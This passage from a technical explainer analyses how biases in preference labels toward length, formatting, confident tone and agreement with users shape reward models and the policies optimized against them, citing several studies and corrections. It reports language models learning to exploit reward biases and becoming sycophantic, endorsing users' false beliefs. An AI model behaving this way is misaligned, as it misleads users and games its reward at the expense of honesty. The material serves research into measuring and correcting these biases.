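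The leaderboard's top model, Skywork-Llama-8B, also shows why correlations between score and length are hard to interpret. Its scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length across the varied responses in RewardBench 2, but it was among the models that penalized verbosity in the math test. When responses differ in content, longer ones can score higher because they contain more of what the model rewards.

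Surface features other than length also affect these scores. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percent. Training against such a reward can teach a policy to sound certain whether or not it is right.

### From a few hundred pairs to a changed policy

Very few biased labels can create a format preference. Zhang and colleagues started with 71,600 UltraFeedback pairs, filtered to exclude responses with bold text or lists. They added pairs in which the formatted version of a response always won, and trained a reward model on each mixture.

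| Biased pairs added | Approximate number | Test pairs in which the formatted version scored higher |
|---|---|---|
| No bold pairs | 0 | 57.5% |
| 0.14% bold | 100 | 61% |
| 0.70% bold | 500 | 88% |
| No list pairs | 0 | 51% |
| 0.14% list | 100 | 71.5% |
| 0.70% list | 500 | 77.5% |

So little data can have such an effect because the other pairs contain no lists and so can't contradict it. The two responses in each added pair differ only in formatting, and the formatted one is always preferred. In an ordinary dataset, where the response with a list is only sometimes preferred, 500 pairs would probably matter less.

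Zhang and colleagues next trained a language model using a reward model whose training data included 0.7 percent bold pairs and 1.4 percent list pairs. They compared three methods with the same number of reward-model queries. Offline DPO samples responses once, from the starting model. Iterative DPO repeats the sampling with the updated model. PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, also scores new responses throughout training.

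| Language model | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.4% | 27.0% |
| Offline DPO | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |
| Iterative DPO | 26.9% | 55.6% |

The methods that kept sampling from the updated model exploited the reward more. This fits a general result on amplification, discussed again under agreement bias. But the whole increase cannot be attributed to the added pairs. Two earlier models, trained from the same starting point against reward models without deliberately added bias, used bold text in 41.5 and 7.9 percent of responses and lists in 48.7 and 57.4 percent. Their reward models were trained on larger preference datasets, which may have contained enough natural format bias to produce similar results.

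The best-of-N experiment has a better comparison because it includes the reward model without added pairs. Under the reward model with both biases, as N rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected responses with bold text grew from 42.8 to 51.9 percent and the share with lists grew from 57.1 to 64.4 percent. Both shares also rose under the reward model without added pairs, though typically by less.

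A policy can learn a bias and still improve overall. During iterative DPO, the model's win rate on a length-controlled version of AlpacaEval rose from 10.2 to 33.1 percent.

### Longer answers are sometimes better

So far γ has stood for a pure bias, but a longer answer may contain a needed explanation, a worked example or a warning that the shorter one omits. In that case some of the preference for length is a preference for content. One can write γ as the sum of two parts:

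γ = (quality that comes with an extra token) + (credit for length itself)

Xing's proof implies that preference labels can be used to estimate only the sum of quality and the length effect. The fitted ranking, which puts B first, is correct if each extra 100 tokens adds 0.3 of quality that the example's values of 1.0 and 0.6 left out, and wrong if length adds no quality. Telling these cases apart requires evidence other than the labels.

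*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) attributes part of the preference for longer responses to "information mass", the amount of information in a response. It compares people's preferences with GPT-4's for three sets of GPT-4 answers, each written under different instructions. The table shows how often each set beat the standard AlpacaEval reference answers. The last column estimates GPT-4's win rate if both answers were equally long.

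| Instruction for the answers | People | GPT-4 | GPT-4, corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 16.0% | 35.2% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 65.8% | 54.1% |
| Improve quality | 66.7% | 70.2% | 49.4% |

If people's judgments are the target, the correction made GPT-4's win rates less accurate in every row. For concise answers, the gap between GPT-4 and people grew from 5 points to 24. But people may also give credit for length. When the reference answers were of similar length, people preferred the concise answers 29.6 percent of the time instead of 10.8, and GPT-4's uncorrected win rates were within about 1 point of people's in all three rows. The length of the reference therefore affected people's judgments, but it is unclear whether they marked the concise answers down for leaving out content or only for being shorter.

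### What length-controlled AlpacaEval assumes

The correction in the last column comes from Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a logistic regression to GPT-4's preferences on 805 instructions:

log-odds that the model beats the baseline = model term + φ × tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term

The tanh makes the effect of length level off as the length difference grows, and each model has its own φ. The instruction term reflects how hard each task is for the baseline. The corrected win rate is the average over instructions with the length difference set to zero.

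This makes the benchmark harder to manipulate. Asking the baseline model, a version of GPT-4, to be concise or verbose moved its win rate against its own standard answers between 22.9 and 64.3 percent before the correction, but only between 41.9 and 51.6 percent after it. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking of 38 models also rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.07). Since the Arena votes were not corrected for length, the increase suggests that GPT-4's judgments had favored length more than people's do, but it does not show that people's own preference for length reflects quality.

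Removing the length term gives the right answer only under several assumptions, one of which is that the term captures no real difference in quality. Dubois and colleagues treat length as an undesirable mediator, meaning that the choice of model affects the verdict through length in a way that doesn't reflect quality. But if a model's answers win because they are longer and more complete, the correction removes that advantage too.

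The regression also has to separate the effect of length from the effects of everything else that varies between prompts. It estimates φ from prompts on which a model wrote relatively more or less than the baseline. If the model writes more when it knows more, φ includes some of the effect of that knowledge. A developer could exploit this by shortening the answers on which the model does badly, so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. Dubois and colleagues penalize large values of φ to discourage this.

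Finally, the data must include both long and short answers from each model. This condition is called positivity, and *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that AlpacaEval does not check it. In one of that paper's experiments, training lengthened a model's answers by 1,883 characters on average. If nearly all of those answers were longer than the baseline's, the corrected win rate would be extrapolated from the shape of the tanh curve.

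### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena uses a similar correction for human votes. The method in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) adds length and three kinds of formatting to the Bradley–Terry regression that ranks the chatbots. Unlike AlpacaEval, it estimates one coefficient per feature for all chatbots together. For answers with a and b tokens, the length feature is

(a − b)/(a + b)

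so 20 tokens matter much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. This expression equals tanh(½ ln(a/b)), which for moderate ratios is close to half the difference between the logarithms of the two lengths. Votes that follow it therefore fit the Bradley–Terry model almost exactly, with a bonus for the logarithm of length.

Length had the largest coefficient, 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. If LMSYS normalized the features to a standard deviation of 1, as is usual, an answer that is relatively longer by one standard deviation wins 56 percent of votes between otherwise equal chatbots. When the regression left out length, the coefficient on lists was 0.111, so most of the apparent preference for lists was associated with length. Correcting for lists alone would have removed part of the length effect and misattributed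 it to lists.

Controlling for style moved Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th place and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. LMSYS cautions that these results are observational. For example, step-by-step reasoning can make an answer longer and more accurate, and the regression would then attribute some of the effect of accuracy to style. LMSYS proposed randomized trials to separate the effects of style and accuracy.

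The effect of style also depends on the task. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena stopped controlling for style by default on its search leaderboard in August 2025 because style affected votes differently there than in ordinary chat. A reward model trained on a mixture of tasks has the same problem, since a single γ would correct too much on some prompts and too little on others.

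Tone also has an effect. In Arena's *Sentiment Control*, answers with a very positive tone won 64 percent of votes against neutral ones. Adjusting for emoji and sentiment along with formatting lowered the rank of an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. This suggests that style accounted for part of its success, though the adjustment has the same observational limits. Arena's operators wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

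### Correcting reward models for length

Adding the order bias b to the training loss works because the reward model cannot see which response came first. A length term in the loss does not solve the problem in the same way:

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) + γ × (length of chosen − length of rejected))

Here the reward r can also depend on length. A reward with no length bonus and γ = 0.3 fits the labels exactly as well as a reward with a bonus of 0.3 and γ = 0, so the developer needs an extra rule to decide how much of the length effect belongs in the reward.

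Zhang and colleagues train a reward model with two outputs whose sum is fitted to the labels. A penalty pushes the first output to be uncorrelated with the amount of formatting and the second to be correlated with it, and the developer is meant to discard the second. This reduced the share of test pairs in which the bold version scored higher from 89 to 54.5 percent, and the share for lists from 92.5 to 54 percent. Accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same or improved. Deleting every pair with bold text or lists also removed the bias, but discarded 57 percent of the data and lowered accuracy on difficult chat prompts from 71.4 to 64.4 percent.

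For length, this rule amounts to assuming that quality and length are uncorrelated in the data. Suppose judges give 0.3 per 100 tokens for length itself, and better responses also tend to be longer, so that quality rises by 0.1 per 100 tokens. The total reward then rises by 0.4 per 100 tokens, and removing the correlation subtracts all of it. The corrected reward is

quality − 0.1 × (length / 100)

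which penalizes length. A response that is better than A by 0.15 but 200 tokens longer would now rank below it. If better responses tend to be shorter, the same rule leaves some of the length bonus in place.

Fein and colleagues avoid this assumption by holding correctness fixed. They record a reward model's activations on long and short correct answers to the same math questions, take the average difference as the direction that represents verbosity, and remove that component before the model computes its score. In DeBERTa, this lowered the correlation between score and length on RewardBench 2 from 0.61 to 0.07. In Skywork-Llama-8B, which had penalized verbosity, it raised the correlation from 0.27 to 0.31.

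Fein and colleagues also tested the correction in best-of-64 selection. On math questions, the average size of the correlation between score and length among answers to the same prompt fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the selected answers rose from 62.1 to 62.8 percent. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1 to 69.3 percent. They call this no worse than the original, but their test allowed a loss of up to 5 points, about the spread among the top five models on the leaderboard. Longer versions that add no value are also harder to make for open-ended writing, so the method has a less reliable starting point there.

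Other corrections, such as the one in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, measure the unwanted features directly, for instance by counting characters and paragraph breaks. These counts are easy to compute, but they do not distinguish a useful paragraph from padding.

Removing the length bonus can still have side effects once a policy optimizes the new reward. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B with a reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. The penalties shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its accuracy on a multiple-choice test did not change. Without a penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels.

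Lamparth and colleagues argue that the penalty shifted optimization from length to confidence, which the reward model also scores highly. Alternatively, a model penalized for length may drop hedges and intermediate reasoning first because they take up tokens. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have concluded that the correction worked.

They also prove that testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses cannot show whether the correction worked, even if the developer knows the true reward of each response. A correction that works, one that shifts the bias to another feature and one that overcorrects can all produce the same test scores, because the optimized policy may write responses unlike any in the test set. They reviewed 30 published corrections and found that none was reported with enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend optimizing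 at least two different starting policies against the corrected reward, then measuring correctness, length, confidence and agreement with the user in the resulting responses.

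## Agreement with the user's stated belief, before and after optimization

Judges can also favor a response because it agrees with a belief the user stated in the prompt. Suppose a user asks whether muscle turns into fat without exercise and says they think it does. One response agrees and another corrects the user. If judges credit the first response for agreeing, the reward model can learn to reward agreement. Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to endorse the user's beliefs even when they are false.

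As with length, random order does not cancel this effect, and neither does a balanced mix of users. The reward model reads the prompt along with the response, so it can learn to favor "yes" for users who believe that muscle turns into fat and "no" for users who believe that it does not. It can learn this even if the two groups are the same size and neither answer gains on average over all prompts.

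### From labels to a reward for agreement

Shapira and colleagues trace this effect from the labels to the trained policy. They consider prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief, and divide the possible responses into those that agree and those that correct the user. Their bias statistic, B, is the average log-odds by which agreeing responses beat correcting ones:

B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

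P is the probability that judges prefer the agreeing response, and the average is over pairs of one agreeing and one correcting response drawn from the starting policy. If there are unlimited labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, each log-odds equals a difference in fitted reward, so B equals the average fitted reward of agreeing responses minus that of correcting ones.

Agreeing responses can win most comparisons with corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose that 90 percent of agreeing responses are harmless and beat any correction 60 percent of the time, while the other 10 percent endorse something dangerous and win only 1 percent of the time. Agreeing responses then win 54 percent of all comparisons with corrections. But the log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the harmless responses and −4.60 for the dangerous ones. Their weighted average, B, is −0.09, so corrections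 have the higher average reward.

If the labels do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, B and the reward gap can have opposite signs. Shapira and colleagues construct an example with two agreeing and two correcting responses in which B is 0.32 but the fitted reward favors correction by 0.07. B is positive because one agreeing response beats one of the corrections 98 percent of the time. Overall, agreeing responses win only 48 percent of their comparisons with corrections. The best Bradley–Terry fit must match that overall win rate, because otherwise raising or lowering the rewards of all agreeing responses by the same amount would improve the fit.

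They also prove that a large enough B guarantees a reward gap in favor of agreement. The threshold depends on the average error of the fitted probabilities and on how lopsided the preferences are. If all observed and fitted probabilities lie between 20 and 80 percent and the fit is off by 2 percentage points on average, any B above 0.125 is enough. In the example with the 98 percent pair, B would have to exceed about 9, so the guarantee is of little use when some preferences are extreme.

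### How optimization changes the share of agreeing responses

Write w for exp(r/β), the factor by which the KL-regularized optimum reweights each response before rescaling. (Shapira and colleagues' own formulas have β in place of 1/β.) Let g be any measurable feature of a response, such as 1 if it agrees with the user and 0 if it does not. Its average under the new policy is

new average of g = average of (g × w) / average of w

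where the averages on the right are under the starting policy. Subtracting the starting average of g gives

change in g = [average of (g × w) − (average of g) × (average of w)] / average of w

The expression in brackets is the covariance of g and w. Optimization therefore makes a feature more common exactly when the feature covaries positively with the exponentiated reward under the starting policy. This can happen even if the feature itself does not raise the reward.

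For agreement, which a response either has or lacks, the result is easier to read in terms of odds:

new odds of agreement = starting odds × (average w of agreeing responses / average w of correcting responses)

When optimization is weak, meaning that β is large compared with the reward differences, w is close to 1 + r/β. If p is the starting share of agreeing responses, the change in that share is approximately

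p × (1 − p) × (average reward gap) / β

With a starting share of 30 percent and a gap of 0.6, this approximation gives an increase of 1.3 percentage points at β = 10, which matches the exact result. At β = 0.1, it gives an impossible increase of 126 points.

The sign of the average reward gap, and hence of B, is guaranteed to predict whether agreement becomes more or less common only when optimization is weak. In the example with the dangerous responses, the average reward favors correction, but agreement becomes less common only if β is above about 10, and then by less than a tenth of a percentage point. At β = 1, agreement rises from 30 to 37 percent because optimization removes the dangerous responses and shifts probability to the harmless agreeing ones, which score higher than any correction.

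Rare responses can also turn an increase in agreement into a decrease. In another of Shapira and colleagues' constructions, all agreeing responses have the same reward, most corrections score lower, and a few score much higher. Suppose agreeing responses score 1, 99 percent of corrections score 0, and the remaining 1 percent score 3. If agreement starts at 30 percent, it rises to 49 percent at β = 1 but falls to 0.2 percent at β = 0.2, because the policy concentrates on the few high-scoring corrections.

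Best-of-N has a similar formula. For a response to be selected, the other N − 1 must all score lower. If U is the share of the starting policy's responses that score no higher than a given response, selection multiplies that response's probability by N × U^(N − 1), assuming no ties. The change in a feature is then

N × covariance(g, U^(N − 1))

Even a tiny bonus can therefore have a large effect if the responses are otherwise equally good. If 30 percent of responses agree with the user before optimization, any positive bonus makes best-of-N select an agreeing response whenever the sample contains one, which happens 51 percent of the time with N = 2 and 99.7 percent with N = 16. Variation in quality weakens the effect. If the quality of both kinds of response follows the same bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a bonus of 0.6 raises the share that agree to 37 percent with N = 2 and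 54 percent with N = 16.

### Flattening and reward shift under optimization

Flattening the reward by a factor c has the same effect as raising β to β/c, so a developer can undo it by multiplying β by c. A bonus for agreeing with the user's stated belief multiplies the odds of agreement by exp(bonus/β), and no choice of β removes the bonus while keeping the rest of the reward.

Suppose that agreeing and correcting responses are equally good, 30 percent of the starting policy's responses agree, and judges add a 0.6 bonus for agreement, the same size as in the length example. The table shows the share of agreeing responses after optimization, with and without flattening by a factor of 0.8.

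| KL coefficient β | Flattening only | Bonus only | Bonus and flattening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 44% | 41% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 59% | 53% |
| 0.2 | 30% | 90% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 99% | 98% |

At β = 0.2, flattening reduces the share of responses that agree with the user's stated belief from 90 to 83 percent. But it also shrinks real differences in quality by the same factor. If the developer lowers β to 0.16 to restore those differences, the share returns to 90 percent.

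Shapira and colleagues note that the effect nearly disappears when the starting policy almost always gives the same kind of response. This holds only under moderate optimization. If 1 percent of responses agree with the user's belief at the start, the bonus raises their share to 17 percent at β = 0.2 and 80 percent at β = 0.1.

A bonus for agreement can also do harm even when agreement declines. If corrections are better by 0.8, they still score 0.2 higher after the bonus, and optimization at β = 0.2 lowers agreement from 30 to 14 percent. Without the bonus, agreement would fall below 1 percent. A decline in sycophancy during training therefore does not prove that the labels are unbiased.

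### Agreement in preference labels

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined whether human preferences favor agreement with the user's beliefs, using 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF's helpfulness data. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted held-out human preferences with 71.3 percent accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

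Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of winning. No feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points. A 56 percent win rate corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.24, which would multiply a response's odds by 11 after optimization at β = 0.1. This is an upper estimate for agreement. The regression controls only for the features that GPT-4 rated.

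*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) separates appropriate agreement from sycophancy. An AI grader placed each response on a seven-level scale from strong challenge to explicit validation of the user's claim, and judged whether the claim was valid. The grader's verdicts on inappropriate agreement matched the majority of three human raters in 92 percent of 299 test cases. The table shows how often the preferred response was more, equally or less agreeable than the other. Community Alignment is a dataset of preferences from people in five countries. The last column excludes equally agreeable pairs.

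| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Unequal pairs won by the more agreeable response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the overall preference for agreement weak, partly because ties are so common. But a reward model learns nothing about the value of agreement from a tie in agreeability, so the last column is closer to what it learns from. A win rate of 59 percent corresponds to log-odds of 0.36. If the reward model learned all of that as a bonus for agreement, optimization at β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of agreeing responses by about 37. However, these raw win rates do not control for quality, and the more agreeable response is often the better one.

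The datasets differ in the more important case, where users hold false beliefs. For invalid moral or interpersonal claims, labelers preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 3.4 in HH-RLHF. In Community Alignment, they preferred the less agreeable response more often, by 2.3 points. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for groups of more than 100 comparisons, and in a group near that size, chance alone could move such a figure by more than 10 points. The contrast is still a reason not to treat a preference for agreement as constant across all human labels.

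Shapira and colleagues suggest that judges might favor agreement with a false belief because the agreeing response seems more supportive or because they hold the belief themselves. If shared belief is an important reason, the bias should be stronger when people label responses to their own prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters judge answers to their own questions, and the large figure for invalid moral claims fits this prediction. But across all claims, the preference for agreement is no stronger in Chatbot Arena than in HH-RLHF, where, according to Bhattacharjee and colleagues, crowdworkers judged responses as if they had written the requests. The datasets also differ in many other ways, so a proper test would compare how prompt writers and independent judges label the same responses to the same prompts.

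Judges who are independent of the user also sometimes prefer agreement with a false belief. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and showed crowdworkers two responses to each, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that argued persuasively for the misconception. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that were harder to recognize as false. These errors may come more from a lack of knowledge than from flattery, but a reward model trained on them would still learn to favor agreement on the hardest topics.

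### Agreement in reward models

Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward models favor agreement with false beliefs. They used question sets from Sharma and colleagues in which the user suggests an answer or challenges the model's first answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that supported the user's position and 64 that put accuracy first. They scored all 128 with public reward models of 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

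On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses had a higher average reward than the corrective ones. The share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher for "Are you sure?" challenges than for suggested answers.

These percentages do not isolate a bonus for agreement. The instructions for the two groups may have produced differences in tone or length, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for. In one of their prompt templates, the user suggests the correct answer. If those prompts count toward the total, some of the measured preference for agreement is appropriate. The experiment also starts from finished reward models, so it does not test whether B in the training labels predicts the reward gap.

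Shapira and colleagues next tested the effect of optimization. They divided the prompts by the sign of the average reward gap and applied best-of-N to responses from a different language model, which was not instructed to agree or correct. As N grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where it had earned the higher average reward and less common on the others, as predicted. Some of this result follows from the mathematics, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and selected the responses. The experiment does show that a gap measured on instructed responses carries over to a model's ordinary responses, and that the average gap usually predicts the direction of the change, although rare responses can cause exceptions.

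They also found that a checkpoint trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from. This single comparison does not establish that the reward gap caused the increase.

Sharma and colleagues found mixed effects with the reward model behind Claude 2, which is now several generations old. When they used it for best-of-N sampling with N up to 32, the selected responses were less likely to adopt a wrong answer suggested by the user or to repeat the user's mistakes. But these responses were still more sycophantic than those the same reward model selected when the user explicitly asked for the truth in the prompt. This is what one would expect if the reward favored truth overall but still gave some credit for agreement. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model came to give more flattering feedback on work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes more often.

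The same reward model preferred a persuasive sycophantic response to a bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. Corrections that explained why the user was wrong usually beat the sycophantic response, though they lost 45 percent of the time on the hardest misconceptions. Much of the 95 percent may therefore reflect a preference for explanations. B also depends on which responses are compared, so a developer whose dataset contains only bare corrections will find a much stronger preference for agreement than one whose dataset includes explanations.

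Reward models have improved greatly since then, but Fein and colleagues still found sycophancy in all five models they had tested for length bias.

### Agreement without biased labels

A reward model can favor agreement with false beliefs even if no judge does. For example, if 80 percent of users' claims are true, and judges prefer agreement by 0.5 in log-odds when a claim is true and correction by 0.5 when it is false, agreeing responses win 57 percent of comparisons. A reward model that cannot tell true claims from false ones then learns a bonus of 0.30 for agreement and applies it to false claims too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raise the same concern about datasets with many valid claims.

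The labels measure exactly what the developer wanted, so this is not a context effect. Better labels would not fix it, but more comparisons involving false claims and a reward model with more factual knowledge might.

In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show that something similar can happen with a reward that is always right. They trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on multiple-choice arithmetic and rewarded only correct answers. Each prompt included a hint from the user that was correct in 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 percent of cases, depending on the training run. They then tested whether changing an incorrect hint changed the model's answers.

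After 100 updates, models trained with hints that were correct at least half of the time followed almost every incorrect hint, while models trained with less accurate hints or none did not. With four answer options, a hint that is right 25 percent of the time is no better than a random guess, but following one that is right half of the time is an easy way for a weak model to earn reward. A model that could already do the arithmetic would gain less from following the hint.

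Soubki and colleagues also used this experiment to test a more general version of the covariance formula. It is known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation, and it applies to each training step:

change in g = covariance(g, new probability / old probability)

For the KL-regularized optimum, the ratio of probabilities is w divided by its average, which gives the formula of Shapira and colleagues. The step-by-step version does not assume that training reaches the optimum. Soubki and colleagues estimated the covariance at each of the 100 updates and summed the estimates. On average over three runs, the totals were within 0.033 of the directly measured change in hint-following, on a scale where 1 means following every incorrect hint.

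The formula can explain a change only after it has happened, because the ratio requires the model from both before and after the update. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common.

When an AI model does the judging, its instructions can also create a preference for agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with grading criteria that either emphasized or played down values such as supportiveness and social harmony. After 1,000 steps, emphasizing these values had produced 2.95 percentage points more inappropriate agreement than playing them down. The researchers had picked these values because they were likely to have this effect. Emphasizing randomly chosen values sometimes increased inappropriate agreement and sometimes reduced it.

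### Penalizing agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward of any response that endorses a false belief. They look for the policy closest to the ordinary KL-regularized optimum that agrees with the user no more often than the starting policy does, and prove that a unique penalty for each prompt achieves this:

penalty = β × ln(average w of agreeing responses / average w of correcting responses)

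If the formula gives a negative number, the penalty is zero. In the example with equal quality and a bonus of 0.6, the penalty is also 0.6, which keeps the share of agreeing responses at 30 percent. Because a separate penalty for each prompt would be impractical, the paper also derives a single penalty that prevents agreement from increasing on average across all prompts that state a false belief.

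Preventing an increase in agreement is a weaker goal than removing the bias. If corrections are better by 0.4, agreeing responses lead by 0.2 after the bonus, so the penalty is only 0.2 and 30 percent of responses still agree. Subtracting the whole bonus would leave only the real difference in quality and reduce agreement to 5 percent at β = 0.2. If corrections are better by 0.8, agreement declines even with the bonus, so the penalty is zero and the full bias remains.

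The penalty also requires a detector that can identify, during training, whether a response agrees with the user and whether the user is wrong. Agreement is hard to detect when a response only hints at it or leaves out an important objection. Optimization amplifies small detection errors. Suppose the detector misses one in ten agreeing responses in the example with equal quality. The missed responses make up 3 percent of the starting policy's responses, but they keep their bonus of 0.6. At β = 0.2, the total share of agreeing responses rises to 55 percent instead of staying at 30, and at β = 0.1 it reaches 95 percent.

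In an earlier, somewhat encouraging experiment, Papadatos and Freedman (2024, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*) trained a simple classifier on a reward model's internal activations to recognize sycophantic responses and subtracted its score from the reward. They asked a language model for feedback on 300 poems that the user claimed to like or dislike, and used best-of-N sampling with N up to 32. As N grew, the feedback depended more on the user's opinion under the original reward and less under the penalized reward.

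Other evidence suggests that such detectors may be fragile. Fein and colleagues corrected for length bias by removing a single direction from the activations, and they class sycophancy among the biases that resist this correction. Subtracting a classifier's score is a different correction, so the two results do not contradict each other. But selecting among 32 responses is a milder test than reinforcement learning, which can gradually move the policy toward responses that the detector misjudges.

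Shapira and colleagues did not train a language model with their penalty, and Soubki and colleagues suggest a similar one without testing it. An end-to-end test would require training one policy with the penalty and one without it, then using a detector not used in training to measure each policy's agreement with the user's stated belief. It would also need prompts on which the user is right, because a policy that contradicts every user would pass a test made up only of false beliefs.

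## Comparing the cases and testing a dataset

The table compares five context effects by what remains of them after averaging over presentations.

| Context effect | Does balanced presentation cancel it? | Does the remainder follow a response feature? | Do the averaged labels fit Bradley–Terry? | Ranking | Under optimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant order bias, random order | Yes, except for flattening | No | Not exactly | Kept within every pair | Weaker; a smaller β mostly makes up for it |
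| Random label flips | Nothing to balance | No | Not exactly | Kept, given enough labels | Weaker; some gains disappear when labels are few |
| Order bias, one source usually first | It would, but the order is unbalanced | Yes, the source's style | Exactly, if that source always comes first | Can reverse | The style spreads |
| Bonus for length | No | Yes, length | Exactly, if the bonus depends only on a response's own length | Can reverse | Responses grow longer |
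| Bonus for agreeing with the user | No | Yes, agreement with the prompt | Exactly, if the bonus is constant | Can reverse | Agreement usually spreads |

Even effects that keep the ranking can make the trained model worse when labels are limited. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) randomly flipped some preference labels, trained language models on them with DPO, and compared these models with one trained on the original labels. The models trained on flipped labels won 45.9 percent of comparisons when 10 percent of labels were flipped and 34.5 percent when 30 percent were flipped. The paper's method gives less weight to suspicious labels. It flagged only about 30 percent of the flipped labels, along with 11 to 13 percent of the others, but the resulting models won 53 to 55 percent of comparisons at every flip rate. The method also won 52.8 percent when no labels were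 flipped, so part of the gain is unrelated to the flips.

### Why a good fit is no reassurance

How well labels fit the Bradley–Terry model doesn't reliably show whether context effects bias the learned reward. Order bias under random order breaks the formula but keeps the ranking within every pair, while a length bonus can reverse the ranking even when the labels fit the formula exactly.

A theorem by Pukdee and colleagues shows how little a perfect fit can mean. They prove that the model fits exactly whenever the winning and losing responses to a prompt come from two independent sources. Suppose a developer skips the judging altogether, marks every answer from a strong model as chosen and marks every answer from a weak model as rejected. The learned score of a response is then

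ln(probability that the strong model writes it / probability that the weak model writes it)

This score rewards anything that distinguishes the two models. If the strong model uses a stock phrase in 20 percent of its answers and the weak model in 5 percent, and the phrase is unrelated to the rest of the answer, using the phrase adds 1.56 to the reward.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) compared how answer order and style affect real AI judges. They built sets of 30 short answers about the Moon. Each answer contained six true or false statements, and its quality was defined as the number of true statements minus false ones. About half of the answers, independently of their quality, also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no content. Fifteen judges compared the answers in both orders. The researchers then fitted a Bradley–Terry model that ignored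 order and style, and checked how many of the five fully correct answers it ranked in the top five.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an estimated order bias of 1.42, but the fit to its labels found all five correct answers in each of three sets. Llama-3.1-8B had an order bias of only 0.35, but the fit to its labels found only half of the correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B gave the empty clauses a bonus of about 1.8. Adding a term for these clauses raised the share found to 82 percent, so style accounts for most of the loss, although Llama is also a weaker judge.

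### Labeling pairs in both orders

To measure order bias, a developer can have the original judges label a sample of pairs in both orders. Some pairs will go to the first slot both times and others to the second slot both times. If the order bias is constant and the two verdicts on a pair are independent,

b = ½ × ln(pairs won twice by the first slot / pairs won twice by the second slot)

The first slot wins both times with probability σ(b + Δ) × σ(b − Δ), and the second slot wins both times with probability σ(−b − Δ) × σ(−b + Δ). Dividing the first probability by the second gives e^(b + Δ) × e^(b − Δ). The true gap, Δ, cancels, leaving e^(2b).

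For example, if a judge with b = 1 labels 1,000 pairs in both orders, and each pair has a true gap of 2, the first slot wins both times in about 256 pairs and the second slot in about 35. The estimate of b is half of ln(256/35), which is 1.0, with a standard error of 0.09.

The formula overstates b for AI judges at temperature zero, because their verdicts hardly vary and the disfavored slot almost never wins in both orders. A better method is to record the judge's probability of choosing each response and take half the difference in log-odds between the two orders. The probabilities also show how close each decision was, which a single verdict does not. In one of Xu and colleagues' experiments, an open-weight judge's probability was between 20 and 80 percent for 43 percent of pairs.

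The next step is to check whether b varies with response features. Suppose responses with lists gain 1.0 from going first and responses without lists gain 0.4. The estimated b will be 1.0 for pairs where both responses have lists, 0.7 for mixed pairs and 0.4 for pairs where neither does. With 1,000 pairs in each group and typical gaps of 2, the difference between 1.0 and 0.4 is about five standard errors. Comparing only mixed pairs with the rest would miss this difference, because the average of 1.0 and 0.4 is also 0.7.

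Such variation suggests that the reward may have shifted. Without separate ratings of each response, it does not prove a shift, because effects that cancel under random order can produce the same labels.

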